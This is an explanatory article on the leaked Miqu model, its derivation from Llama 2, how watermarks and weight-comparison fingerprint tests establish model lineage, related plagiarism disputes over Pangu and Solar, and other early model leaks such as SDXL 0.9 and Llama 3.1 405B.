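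Meta had reported 68.9% on MMLU for Llama 2 70B, so the 75.5% suggests that Mistral's training improved the model considerably, although part of the gain may come from instruction fine-tuning. Using a different program and 313 MMLU questions, Nexesenex got only 47% from a 2-bit copy and 50% from a 3-bit one. Most of the gap probably comes from how that program scored answers, because a version of Llama 2 70B got only 36% on it.

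Miqu did less well in another test, a set of German exams on data protection. It answered 17 of 18 multiple-choice questions correctly but did not follow an instruction to reply only "OK" when given information. Mixtral, which anyone could download legally, answered all 18 correctly and followed the instruction. Miqu was probably one of the best models that people could run at home in January 2024, but the comparisons with GPT-4 relied on very few tests.

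### Converting the files back to 16 bits

Miqu Dev had posted only quantized GGUF files, but most tools for fine-tuning and merging expected 16-bit weights in PyTorch's format. Two users, alpindale and 152334H, therefore each converted the largest file. In *Conversion to pytorch*, alpindale asked how the second conversion worked, and 152334H described three stages. First, llama.cpp's tool expanded every weight to 16 bits. A modified script then extracted the tensors, and a third program renamed and rearranged them for PyTorch. The last stage was easy to get wrong because llama.cpp stores some attention matrices in a different order. 152334H wrote that the new version had "rotated less wrongly" than alpindale's.

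The conversion did not restore the lost precision. Suppose the 5-bit file allows only multiples of 0.002 for a certain group of weights, so original values of 0.0131 and 0.0137 both round to 0.014. The converted file could store either original value, but nobody can tell which one produced the 0.014, so it stores 0.014. The file grows from 48.8 GB to about 138 GB without gaining any information about the original model.

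To check the conversion, 152334H gave the same creative writing prompt to the 5-bit file and the converted one. The two answers were identical for 22 words and then diverged. A correct conversion should produce roughly this result, because the two programs round their calculations slightly differently, and once they choose different words, the rest of the answer changes. The check did not measure how much either copy differed from Mistral's original, which nobody outside the company could run.

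Another user, jukofyork, suggested in *Remove extra degrees of freedom* combining all three files to recover some of the lost detail. The coarser files might narrow down the possible original values if they had rounded the weights differently.

Whether this works depends on where the rounding boundaries fall. Suppose a fine scale divides the range from 0 to 1 into four equal parts and places a number between 0.25 and 0.5. A coarse scale with two equal parts adds nothing, because it only shows that the number is below 0.5. But if a coarse scale with three equal parts places the number in the lowest third, the number must lie between 0.25 and 0.333. The numbers of levels in Miqu's files are powers of two, so jukofyork came to doubt that the smaller files would add much. However, the boundaries do not line up perfectly, because llama.cpp calculates the scales differently for each format. A user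 called Noeda began writing code to test the idea on Llama 2, whose original weights were available for comparison, but posted no result in the thread.

The missing precision hardly mattered for everyday use, since 5-bit copies of such models perform almost as well as the originals. In the thread *Miqu / Mistral Medium f16 / bf16 weights*, Nexesenex still asked Mistral to publish the 16-bit version, but the thread contains no reply.

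### What Mensch confirmed

Most of what outsiders know about Miqu's history comes from a short post by Mensch. He confirmed that the weights were Mistral's and that someone at a customer company had leaked them. He wrote that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could start working quickly with "a few selected customers". He added that pretraining had finished on the day Mistral 7B was released.

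Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) is dated 27 September 2023. Llama 2 had appeared on 18 July, so pretraining took at most 71 days, and probably less, since Mistral first had to wait for its machines. The date does not apply to the leaked file itself. Miqu followed instructions, so Mistral must have fine-tuned it after pretraining, which it could have done at any time up to January.

"Retrained from Llama 2" most naturally means continued pretraining, in which Mistral started from Meta's weights and trained them on a large amount of new text. The phrase could also mean that Mistral copied the architecture and trained it from random weights, but the later statistical comparison supports the first reading. Mensch did not say how much text Mistral used or where it came from, so nobody can work out how much of Miqu's ability came from Mistral's training and how much from Meta's.

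He also described the model as one Mistral had "distributed quite openly", although only a few selected customers had received it and the public had never heard of it. He may have meant that Mistral shared the weights freely with those customers, or he may have wanted to make the leak sound less serious.

### Was Miqu Mistral Medium?

Mensch had not mentioned Mistral Medium, but many people went further and linked Miqu to it. Smol AI's *Model*, an automated digest of online discussions, described Miqu in a headline as "confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint". Nexesenex called it a leak of "Mistral Medium Alpha". The maker of one derived model was more careful and wrote "allegedly".

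The circumstantial evidence for a close relationship between Miqu and mistral-medium is fairly good. When Mistral opened its online service on 11 December 2023, Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) described mistral-medium as a "prototype model" being tested in a deployed setting. Mistral had already published the other two chat models on the service. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 1.0* gives mistral-medium a context of 32k, the same as Miqu's. The two models also answered questions similarly, and a young company with limited computing power might well have based its best paid service on a large model it had just finished.

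But Mistral had more than ten weeks between the end of Miqu's pretraining and the launch of the service. In that time it could have trained the same model further or replaced it. Miqu and the service's model could also have learned their style from the same fine-tuning data, even if their weights had different origins. Mensch called Miqu an old model and said Mistral had made good progress since, which suggests that the company had something better by January at least.

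Benchmark scores don't show whether Miqu and Mistral Medium were the same model. Miqu scored higher than Mistral Medium on EQ-Bench and lower on MT-Bench, and quantization would have caused small differences even between copies of the same model. Miqu was most likely an earlier relative of Mistral Medium, but Mistral is not known to have confirmed this.

When Mistral AI launched Mistral Large in February 2024, it wrote that it was keeping mistral-medium but not updating it for now. It retired Mistral Medium on 16 June 2025. Until then, anyone could have compared Miqu's and Mistral Medium's answers to thousands of prompts, but now researchers have only the Mistral Medium answers that people saved. Comparing the weights directly would provide much stronger evidence, but only Mistral could do that.

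### Mistral's first customers

The leak gave outsiders a look at how Mistral AI, then a young company, found its first customers. In September 2023 Mistral announced that it would offer proprietary models that customers could run on their own machines or in a private cloud, as "white-box solutions" with both the weights and the code. Its online service did not open to the public until December. A customer that wanted to start earlier, or that could not send confidential documents to an outside server, needed its own copy of the model.

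Mistral also needed a large model quickly, and its own public model had only 7.3 billion parameters. By starting from Llama 2, it could offer a model almost ten times that size within weeks of getting its cluster, without repeating the training Meta had already paid for. Mistral was also competing with Meta at the time, advertising that Mistral 7B outperformed the 13B version of Llama 2.

The Llama 2 licence allowed Mistral to modify the model and sell the result, as long as it gave recipients a copy of the licence, kept Meta's copyright notice on any copies of Llama and followed Meta's rules on acceptable use. Mistral was far too small to need the separate permission that Meta required of the largest companies. The licence did not require Mistral to publish its version or tell the public about it, and Meta began requiring a visible "Built with" credit only with Llama 3. Mistral's silence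 before January therefore did not breach the terms, though it is unknown whether the company gave its customers the required documents.

The licence also banned using Llama 2 or its output to improve any language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. If Mistral had trained its independent models on Miqu's answers, Meta might have had grounds to complain, but there is no evidence that Mistral did so.

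### "Might consider attribution"

Mensch also proposed an edit to the upload page's description, titled "might consider attribution", which VentureBeat reported as a comment. One version of the description, in Hugging Face's *miqu 70b*, has the words "Leaked from" above a large letter M drawn in block characters, resembling Mistral's logo. The drawing is probably his, because his edit brought the description to 8.5 kB. The original text takes up less than 1 kB, and several thousand bytes of block characters would account for the difference.

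There was some irony in the request, since Mistral had not publicly credited Meta for the model either.

There is no known takedown notice. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove the files. The page was apparently still up in 2026. One user asked for the model's removal in the thread *Ethical issue(s)*, arguing that leaving it online would discourage companies from sharing their work. Most replies were hostile. Several people promised to upload the files again if they disappeared, and one claimed that Llama 2 would never have existed without the first LLaMA leak, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

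Mensch did not say why Mistral let the matter go, but the reasons may have been practical. Removal notices had not stopped LLaMA from spreading, and Miqu was already on many people's computers. Mistral depended on the goodwill of people who used its open models, and an old model that came close to GPT-4 on one test was good publicity for the new ones. A notice would also have required Mistral to claim copyright in the weights, which was as legally uncertain as it had been for Meta.

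Mistral tolerated the upload, but that did not make the model legal to use. In a Hugging Face thread about the missing licence, one user pointed out that this made the model proprietary by default, and another asked Mensch to release it as open source. He is not known to have done so. People running Miqu at home could ignore the lack of a licence, but a company that put it in a product would have been relying on Mistral not to object.

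### How a watermark could identify the customer

Mensch mentioned a watermark, so Mistral may have been able to trace the leak from the file alone. He did not explain how the watermark worked.

Suppose Mistral chooses a million of the model's 69 billion weights and assigns each customer a secret random list of a million plus and minus signs, one for each chosen weight. In that customer's copy, it raises each chosen weight by 0.00002 if its sign is plus and lowers it by 0.00002 if its sign is minus. These changes are far too small to affect the model's answers.

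When a copy leaks, Mistral subtracts its original weights from the leaked ones. It multiplies each difference by the matching sign on a customer's list and adds up the products. If the list belongs to the customer whose copy leaked, every product is positive and the total is 1,000,000 × 0.00002 = 20. With another customer's list, about half the products are negative and the total is close to zero.

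Such a mark can survive quantization even though each change is much smaller than the rounding step. Suppose the quantized file stores multiples of 0.002. A shift of 0.00002 is a hundredth of a step, so about 99 in 100 of the marked weights round to the same value as before. The other one in 100 crosses a rounding boundary, and its stored value moves by 0.002. On average the weights still shift by 0.00002, so the expected total is still 20.

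Rounding adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.002/√12, or about 0.00058. These partly cancel, so the noise in a sum of a million of them is only about 0.58 (√1,000,000 × 0.00058). A total of 20 is about 35 times larger, and chance would practically never produce it. In a 2-bit copy, with steps perhaps ten times as wide, the total would be only about 3.5 times the noise, but Mistral could raise that ratio by marking more weights.

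A watermark in the last few binary digits of each 16-bit number would disappear in quantization, because rounding removes those digits. A developer could instead train each copy to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt. Quantization would probably preserve this, but each customer's copy would need a separate round of training. The developer could also mark a copy by changing the order of the units in the feed-forward layers, which doesn't affect the output if the matrices on both sides follow the same order.

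None of these methods is secure against a determined leaker. Two customers who compared their copies would find the differences and could average out the marks. Long fine-tuning or merging the model with another would weaken a numerical mark, though Miqu's leaker probably did nothing this elaborate.

It isn't known which method Mistral used, whether every customer's copy had its own mark, or whether Mistral added the mark before or after quantization. It is also unclear whether Mistral supplied the quantized files or the employee made them from a 16-bit copy. Nexesenex thought the 2-bit file had most likely come from a 16-bit original, but that fits both explanations.

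It is also uncertain whether the watermark led Mistral to the leaker. Mistral blamed a customer's employee within three days, which is consistent with a watermark it could read quickly. But such a watermark identifies a customer's copy, and finding out which employee had posted it would have taken other evidence, such as an admission or the customer's records. The customer might instead have reported the leak. Mensch may also have mentioned the watermark mainly to warn other customers. No outsider is known to have found it.

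### Models made from Miqu

Hobbyists began adapting Miqu almost immediately, mostly starting from 152334H's 16-bit conversion. Hugging Face lists 25 fine-tunes and 50 merges of that version, although 152334H had attached a "NOMERGE" licence that forbade people to combine the weights with those of other models. The licence probably had no force, since 152334H had converted somebody else's model without permission.

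Senku, an early fine-tune of Miqu, scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench according to its maker's Hugging Face description, slightly above the 83.5 that N8 Programs had reported for Miqu. *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5* describes a version for role-playing and fiction that kept the 32k context.

The oddest was a 103B model made entirely from Miqu. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* gives the recipe, which stacks layers 1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80, so the middle 40 layers appear twice. Each layer has about 0.86 billion weights, so 120 layers and the vocabulary matrices come to about 103 billion. The maker credited Mistral with the "original (unreleased) model" and urged users to try the company's newer official ones.

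## How comparing weights shows which model came from which

Miqu's layout and tokenizer pointed to Llama 2, but another developer could have copied those. The weights are better evidence, because models trained separately have unrelated numbers in matching places, even when their architecture and data are the same. When a developer starts from another model's weights, the numbers usually stay close enough to the originals for a fairly simple test to detect the connection.

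### Why separately trained models don't match

Each feed-forward part of a transformer contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of incoming weights and column of outgoing weights. These weights are random at first, and the role a unit takes on during training depends largely on its starting weights. If unit 17 comes to respond to dates in one model, a different unit, such as 9,204, might do so in a model that started from different random weights, or several units might do so together. Comparing unit 17 across the two models would then mean comparing units with unrelated roles.

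LLaMA 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each layer, and the number of ways to order them has almost 40,000 digits. Reordering them doesn't change the model's answers, as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. Training doesn't favour any particular order.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) explains why a model keeps its original arrangement when it is trained further. Training changes the weights in directions that reduce the model's errors. Rearranging the units or rotating the model's whole coordinate system leaves the errors unchanged, so training doesn't push the weights in those directions. This holds exactly for some training methods but only approximately for AdamW, which Meta used for LLaMA.

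They also tested this by training four small models from two random starting points on two datasets, one of general web pages and one of mathematics. Models with the same starting point matched clearly, while those with different starting points showed no significant match, whatever data they had learned from. The attention matrices of models with different starting points still shared some broad patterns, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) notes that models with the same architecture tend to converge on a common, limited set of directions. The weights of "unrelated" models can therefore be statistically similar even though their individual units don't correspond.

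### Cosine similarity

The simplest measure multiplies each weight in one matrix by the weight in the same position in the other, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the two matrices:

cos(*A*, *B*) = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ ÷ (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the matrices are identical or differ only in scale, and close to 0 for large matrices of unrelated random numbers. Suppose model B is a fine-tune of model A, and both have four hidden units, each with two incoming weights.

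| Hidden unit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| 3 | (2, −2) | (2, −1) |
| 4 | (−2, −3) | (−2, −3) |

The products add up to 35, and the squares add up to 36 for each model, so the similarity is 35/36, or 0.97.

A high similarity between two models' weights means little without a baseline. In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a South Korean company, accused Upstage, another South Korean company, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a similarity of 96.8% between some of the models' LayerNorm weights, the short vectors that keep numbers in a stable range. Upstage replied that these weights were about 0.0004% of the model and that the similarity was a statistical illusion, Asia Business Daily reported.

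Cosine similarity can be misleadingly high. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) score 0.99 because all their numbers are close to 1. Subtracting each list's average first turns cosine similarity into ordinary correlation, which is −0.5 for these lists. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* accepts that LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and that a score of 0.99 needs to be compared with the scores of other model pairs. The dispute ended within days with a public apology and technical verification, according to Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*.

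### Shuffling the hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models*, by Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University, gets its baseline by shuffling the units of one of the two models being compared. If models A and B were trained independently, A's units could just as well have come out in any other order, so shuffling them should not change the models' similarity on average. If B came from A, shuffling should destroy the match.

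The four units in the example have 24 possible orders. The original order gives 0.97, and the other 23 give values from −0.86 to 0.69. If the models were unrelated, the original order would have a 1 in 24 chance of giving the highest value. The p-value, the probability of a match at least this good by chance, is therefore 1/24, or about 0.04.

Nobody can try every order in a real model, so the test draws *T* random ones. If *k* of the shuffled copies are at least as similar as the original,

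*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*T* + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues used the distance between the weights instead of their cosine similarity, but for a single matrix both measures rank the shuffles identically. The p-value is valid whatever data either model was trained on. The test requires assumptions about the training of only one of the models, so a developer can test a rival's model without trusting the rival's account of how it was trained.

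To get much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, the researchers devised a faster version:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every hidden unit in one model's layer and every unit in the other's.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order. If *d* is the difference between a unit's number and its partner's, and *h* is the number of units, the rank correlation is *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*h*(*h*² − 1)).
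4. Convert *r* to a p-value using *t* = *r*√((*h* − 2) ÷ (1 − *r*²)) and the standard t-distribution, then combine the p-values from all layers.

In the example, every unit pairs with its own counterpart, so *r* = 1. If units 1 and 2 had swapped partners, Σ*d*² would be 2 and *r* would be 0.8. Real layers are so wide that a much weaker match is enough to be statistically significant. With 11,008 units, an *r* of 0.1 gives a *t* of about 10.5, and a value that high would occur by chance less than once in a trillion trillion trials.

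### Results for the Llama models and Miqu

Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to 21 models with the 7B Llama architecture, which make 210 pairs. Public records showed that 69 pairs were related and 141 were not. The faster test gave each related pair a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic handles. The unrelated pairs had p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. A threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag about seven of them. A far stricter threshold would remove these errors without missing a related pair.

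Comparing the models' next-word predictions was a much less reliable way to tell which model came from which. Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the first LLaMA's did, even though Meta trained Code Llama from Llama 2 and trained the first LLaMA separately.

The researchers also trained two 7B models on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They compared the two models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and found no sign of a relationship. One of the 16 p-values was 0.027, but about one in 20 should fall below 0.05 by chance.

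For the 70B models, they compared Llama 2 with three others of the same architecture.

| Compared with Llama 2 70B | p-value |
|---|---|
| Miqu | below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K | 0.539 |

This is very strong evidence that Mistral did not train Miqu from new random weights. The signal survived Mistral's own training, the quantization of the leaked file and its conversion back to 16 bits. But the p-value doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. Outsiders infer that from the release dates and Mensch's statement that Mistral had retrained Llama 2.

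### Disguised copies

Someone who wants to hide a copy can reorder its hidden units after training. In the small example, swapping units 1 and 4 in model B lowers the similarity from 0.97 to −0.28. If the copier also swaps the matching columns in the next matrix, the model gives exactly the same answers as before, but the tests above no longer work.

Zhu and colleagues get around this by using two incoming matrices in Llama's feed-forward part, called gate and up. The model multiplies each unit's gate value by the same unit's up value, so a copier has to reorder both matrices in the same way. The robust test runs text through both models and pairs the units of one with those of the other twice, once by gate values and once by up values. The two pairings agree if one model is a disguised copy of the other, even though neither pairing follows the original order. If the models are unrelated,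 each pairing is close to random, so the two don't agree.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly, as real p-values would be. It also detected all 69 related pairs. The team then tried to defeat it in two ways.

The researchers first rotated the coordinate system of Llama 2 7B, adjusting the other weights so that its answers stayed the same. HuRef, an earlier fingerprint, had scored ordinary fine-tunes at 0.99 or more, but it scored this copy at about 0.1 or less, roughly the same as unrelated models. The robust test still detected the copy. The researchers also replaced single feed-forward parts of a fine-tune with wider ones trained from scratch to imitate them. The test detected the relationship in all 32 layers, and the weakest result was about 10⁻²⁶. A cleverer disguise may still defeat the test, because nobody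 can list every change that leaves a model's answers intact.

The same method can show which layers a developer dropped when shrinking a model. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. The method showed that Meta had dropped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29.

### Newer fingerprints

Researchers have since published many other "fingerprints", measurements meant to identify a model's family. Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, needs only the matrices that turn tokens into lists of numbers. It finds the rotation that best aligns one model's matrix with the other's, then the reordering of columns closest to that rotation. The agreement between the two is a number *c*, which can't exceed *n*, the width of the model. For unrelated models the p-value is roughly

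*p* ≈ *n*! × e^(−*c*²/2),

where *n*! allows for the number of possible reorderings.

They tested it on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small Alibaba model with a width of 896. They gave it a different tokenizer, replaced its token matrix with zeros and trained it on 12 billion tokens. At first *c* was 94.5, too low to count as a match. By the end it was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The new token matrix had taken on the orientation of the old weights around it, so changing the tokenizer doesn't hide a model's origin for long.

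MDIR also identified the origin of all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, another pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu's test had matched only 13 of them, and MDIR gave the same matches for those 13.

On LeaFBench, a collection of models with known relationships, Zhang and Goldstein compared MDIR with four earlier methods.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MDIR | 100% |
| PDF | 99.6% |
| HuRef | 99.2% |
| REEF | 89.2% |
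| Gradient | 81.2% |

*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) also reports a perfect score, on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, with a method that takes less than 30 seconds on a single graphics card. Perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that every weight-based method it compared perfectly separated related from unrelated models when nobody had altered them further.

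AWM and several other methods use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations. After subtracting the average of each column from matrices *X* and *Y*,

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² ÷ (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When each model's fingerprint is a single column of numbers, this is simply the squared correlation. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it then treats positive and negative correlations alike, so 0.9 and −0.9 both score 0.81.

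False matches are a serious weakness of some methods. REEF, which applies CKA to a model's internal values as it processes text, gave scores above 0.9 to some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have no known connection. *SELF* (2025) describes how an accuser could deliberately choose input tokens to make HuRef's fingerprint of Qwen1.5 7B look very similar to that of the unrelated Llama 2 7B. Training data can also mislead these methods. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that existing methods largely tracked how similar the training texts were, and proposes a fingerprint based on the random starting weights.

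Developers can also plant a fingerprint, as Mistral did with its watermark. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes one that an owner can read from a model's answers, without access to the weights. After 4-bit quantization, 97% to 100% of its coded bits were still correct. This fingerprint helps only developers who planted it before the model got out, whereas the other methods work on models already in circulation.

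### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Each layer in this kind of model has several alternative feed-forward parts and sends each token through only some of them. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B by "upcycling", which means copying a smaller model's weights into a larger mixture of experts and continuing training.

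Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, set out the group's method, which LeaFBench comparisons call PDF. For each layer they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in an attention matrix, a measure of how widely the weights are spread. This reduces the matrix to one number per layer, σ₁, σ₂ and so on up to σ_L. They rescaled each list to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated the correlation between the two models' lists:

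*r* = (1/*L*) Σ *z*ₗ(A) *z*ₗ(B), where *z*ₗ = (σₗ − average) ÷ standard deviation of the list.

Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four types of attention matrix, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward parts of Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B also looked very similar.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend hardware, and that the accusers' analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

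zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's program code, but code is separate from weights. Huawei had said it used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

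Pangu's different tokenizer is weak evidence that Huawei didn't derive it from another model. HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint* suggested that the developers had changed the vocabulary, and Zhang and Goldstein's experiment with Qwen2.5 0.5B shows that such a change is feasible.

The accusers' measure doesn't change when someone reorders the hidden units or multiplies the matrices of all layers by the same constant. It also gave the expected result for Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller model. Its 99.6% accuracy on LeaFBench suggests that it usually works.

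But it discards almost all the information in the weights. It compares two short lists instead of matching thousands of units, and if the spread of the weights changes gradually with depth in both models, the lists will correlate strongly whether or not the models are related. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 6 have a correlation of 0.99. Yoon and colleagues write that the patterns reflect a model's architecture as well as its training history. Scores within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which overlaps the range for most other pairs, and 12 models are too few to show how often unrelated ones reach 0.93.

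The correlation is a good reason for suspicion, but it isn't proof. The paper also accuses Huawei's staff of misconduct and of fabricating their technical report, though a match between the layers' standard deviations can't show what anyone at Huawei knew or intended. Both models' weights are public, and comparing them unit by unit is a better test of whether one came from the other.

### Long training, pruning and quantization

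Ordinary changes weaken the signal, but seldom enough to hide it.

| Change | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of Llama 2 7B on 750 billion tokens | Zhu and colleagues | p below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Pruning Llama 3.1 8B to 1B | Zhang and Goldstein | p about 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ |
| Quantizing GPT-2 | *Training Leaves Traces* | Lineage score at least 0.996 |
| Fine-tuning or pruning GPT-2 | *Training Leaves Traces* | Lineage score at least 0.855 |
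| Distilling GPT-2 into a new model | *Training Leaves Traces* | Lineage score about 0.002 |

The first row refers to Llemma, a mathematics model whose additional training amounted to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. Zhang and Goldstein report strong results even after training on trillions of additional tokens. The signal may not last indefinitely, but a developer who trains for that long gives up much of the saving from copying.

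Quantization does little harm to the comparison because the rounding errors largely cancel, as they do when a developer checks for a watermark. For a similar reason, adding random noise does little to hide a model's origin. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the weights to the token matrix of Llama 3.2 3B, MDIR's alignment was still 99% of its maximum. The model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would give.

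The tests are much less useful for drawing a family tree. They can show that three models are related without showing which two are closest. Zhang and Goldstein also count two models as related if they only began from the same random numbers, which could happen within one company without anyone copying trained weights. A file that matches no known model might be a new model or just untrained random numbers, and a different kind of test is needed to tell which.

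A match also reveals little about training data. Two descendants of Llama 2 can match even if they learned from completely different text, and separate models can learn from the same text without their weights matching. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, changes behaviour without making the weights match. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a Llama-based model that learned from DeepSeek's answers and agreed with DeepSeek's choice of first word 10 percentage points more often, even though the two shared no weights. Comparing weights would therefore show that the developer hadn't copied DeepSeek's model, but not whether it had trained on DeepSeek's answers. Similarly, a comparison would show that Alpaca came from LLaMA, but not that an OpenAI model wrote its 52,000 training examples.

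## Planned releases that came out early, 2023 to 2025

Identifying Miqu took investigation because Mistral had never announced the model. When a model leaks shortly before its planned release, anyone can soon check the leaked details against the official files and papers. This happened with Stability AI's image generator SDXL 0.9 in July 2023, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models in August 2025.

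### SDXL 0.9, July 2023

Stability AI released SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, in stages, as it had the original, even though the original had leaked during its research stage in 2022. In June 2023, the company offered researchers the weights of version 0.9 for a limited period so that it could collect feedback and refine the model before a general release planned for mid-July. Researchers had to request access through Hugging Face with an academic email address, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research. Everyone else could make pictures with the model on the company's Clipdrop website but could not download it.

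In early July someone shared the weights in a torrent. Aituts' *Stable Diffusion XL LEAK + Midjourney V6 coming NEXT month*, a newsletter sent a day later, reported that the files were spreading fast and that the official release had been due on 18 July. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The most likely source is an approved applicant, as with LLaMA.

The torrent was reportedly 91.3 GB. Stability AI said the whole system had 6.6 billion parameters, which would take only 26.4 GB at 32 bits per weight, or 13.2 GB at 16. The torrent therefore probably held several copies of the same weights in different file formats.

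#### Base model and refiner

The 6.6 billion parameters are split between two models that run in sequence. The base model, with 3.5 billion parameters, does most of the noise removal and produces a compressed picture that still contains some noise. The second model, the refiner, removes the rest and adds fine detail. In a run of 40 steps, the base model might do the first 32 and the refiner the last 8. The refiner can specialize because the late steps mostly affect texture, after the early steps have settled what is in the picture and where.

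Subtracting the base model's parameters from the total leaves 3.1 billion for the refiner. Splitting the work between two models also makes the system easier to run, because a program can load one at a time. At 16 bits the two together take 13.2 GB, but the base model alone takes 7 GB, and Stability AI said a graphics card with 8 GB of memory was enough.

Stability AI had already announced most of this in June, including both parameter counts, the function of the second stage, and the larger of the two text encoders that process the prompt, OpenCLIP ViT-G/14. It had compared the new system with the April test version, a single model with 3.1 billion parameters. The leak added the configuration files, with details such as the number of layers at each level of the network. It also gave people without academic addresses a model they could run and adapt at home. Aituts noted that the online version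 had offered few settings.

A user reported on the model's Hugging Face discussion page that the number of transformer layers in the configuration did not match the SDXL paper. The paper gives 0, 2 and 10 transformer layers for the three levels of the U-Net, while the configuration has 1, 2 and 10. The two probably describe the same network, because the first level has no attention layers and the software therefore ignores the 1. Someone who had only the leaked configuration could easily have thought that the first level had a transformer layer.

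#### Stability AI's reaction and version 1.0

The company's public reaction was mild. Joe Penna, who worked on the model at Stability AI, joined a Reddit thread about the leak and wondered whether he was proud of its users. But Stability AI also asked Hugging Face to take copies down. In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, a thread with the same title as the one about Stable Diffusion 1.5, a Hugging Face employee told an uploader that the company had found infringing files in a collection that also held other models. The thread doesn't include a version number, but it refers to the SDXL files as a "leaked model", which fits 0.9 and not the openly published 1.0.

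Hugging Face made the collection private and offered to let the uploader publish it again without the SDXL files. It asked for a "force-push", which rewrites a collection's history, because the Hub keeps earlier versions and visitors can still download a file deleted in the ordinary way. The uploader replied that the SDXL folder was gone, and the employee closed the thread. The removal had no effect on the torrent, just as Meta's notices had none the year LLaMA leaked.

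Stability AI published version 1.0 on 26 July, eight days after the date Aituts had reported and about three weeks after the leak. There is no evidence that the leak caused the delay, and the company had said in June that the timing was not yet confirmed. Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0* gives the same parameter counts as before, 3.5 and 6.6 billion, and the company's *SD-XL 1.0-refiner Model Card* describes the same division between base model and refiner. The weights were different, though. Penna told users to expect a new base model, refiner and VAE, along with a LoRA.

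The new weights made what people had built with the leaked ones less useful. A LoRA trained on version 0.9 is a set of changes to that version's weights, so it works as intended on version 1.0 only to the extent that the two versions' weights are close. Hobbyists who had spent three weeks adapting 0.9 therefore had to retest their work on 1.0 and perhaps retrain.

### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

By July 2024 Meta's policy was to publish its models' weights. Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model so far, was due for release on 23 July, but a copy leaked about a day earlier. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the files totalled almost 820 GB and came from a Hugging Face repository, and that the leak had spread through 4chan.

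The repository was reportedly called "miqu-2", after the model that had leaked in January. Mistral had nothing to do with this one, which shows that an uploader's label can be unreliable. The name also casts doubt on GenAI360's description of the leak as accidental, a word the newsletter put in quotation marks. Someone at Meta or a partner company who made a repository public too soon is unlikely to have given it that name. More likely, a person with early access copied the files on purpose.

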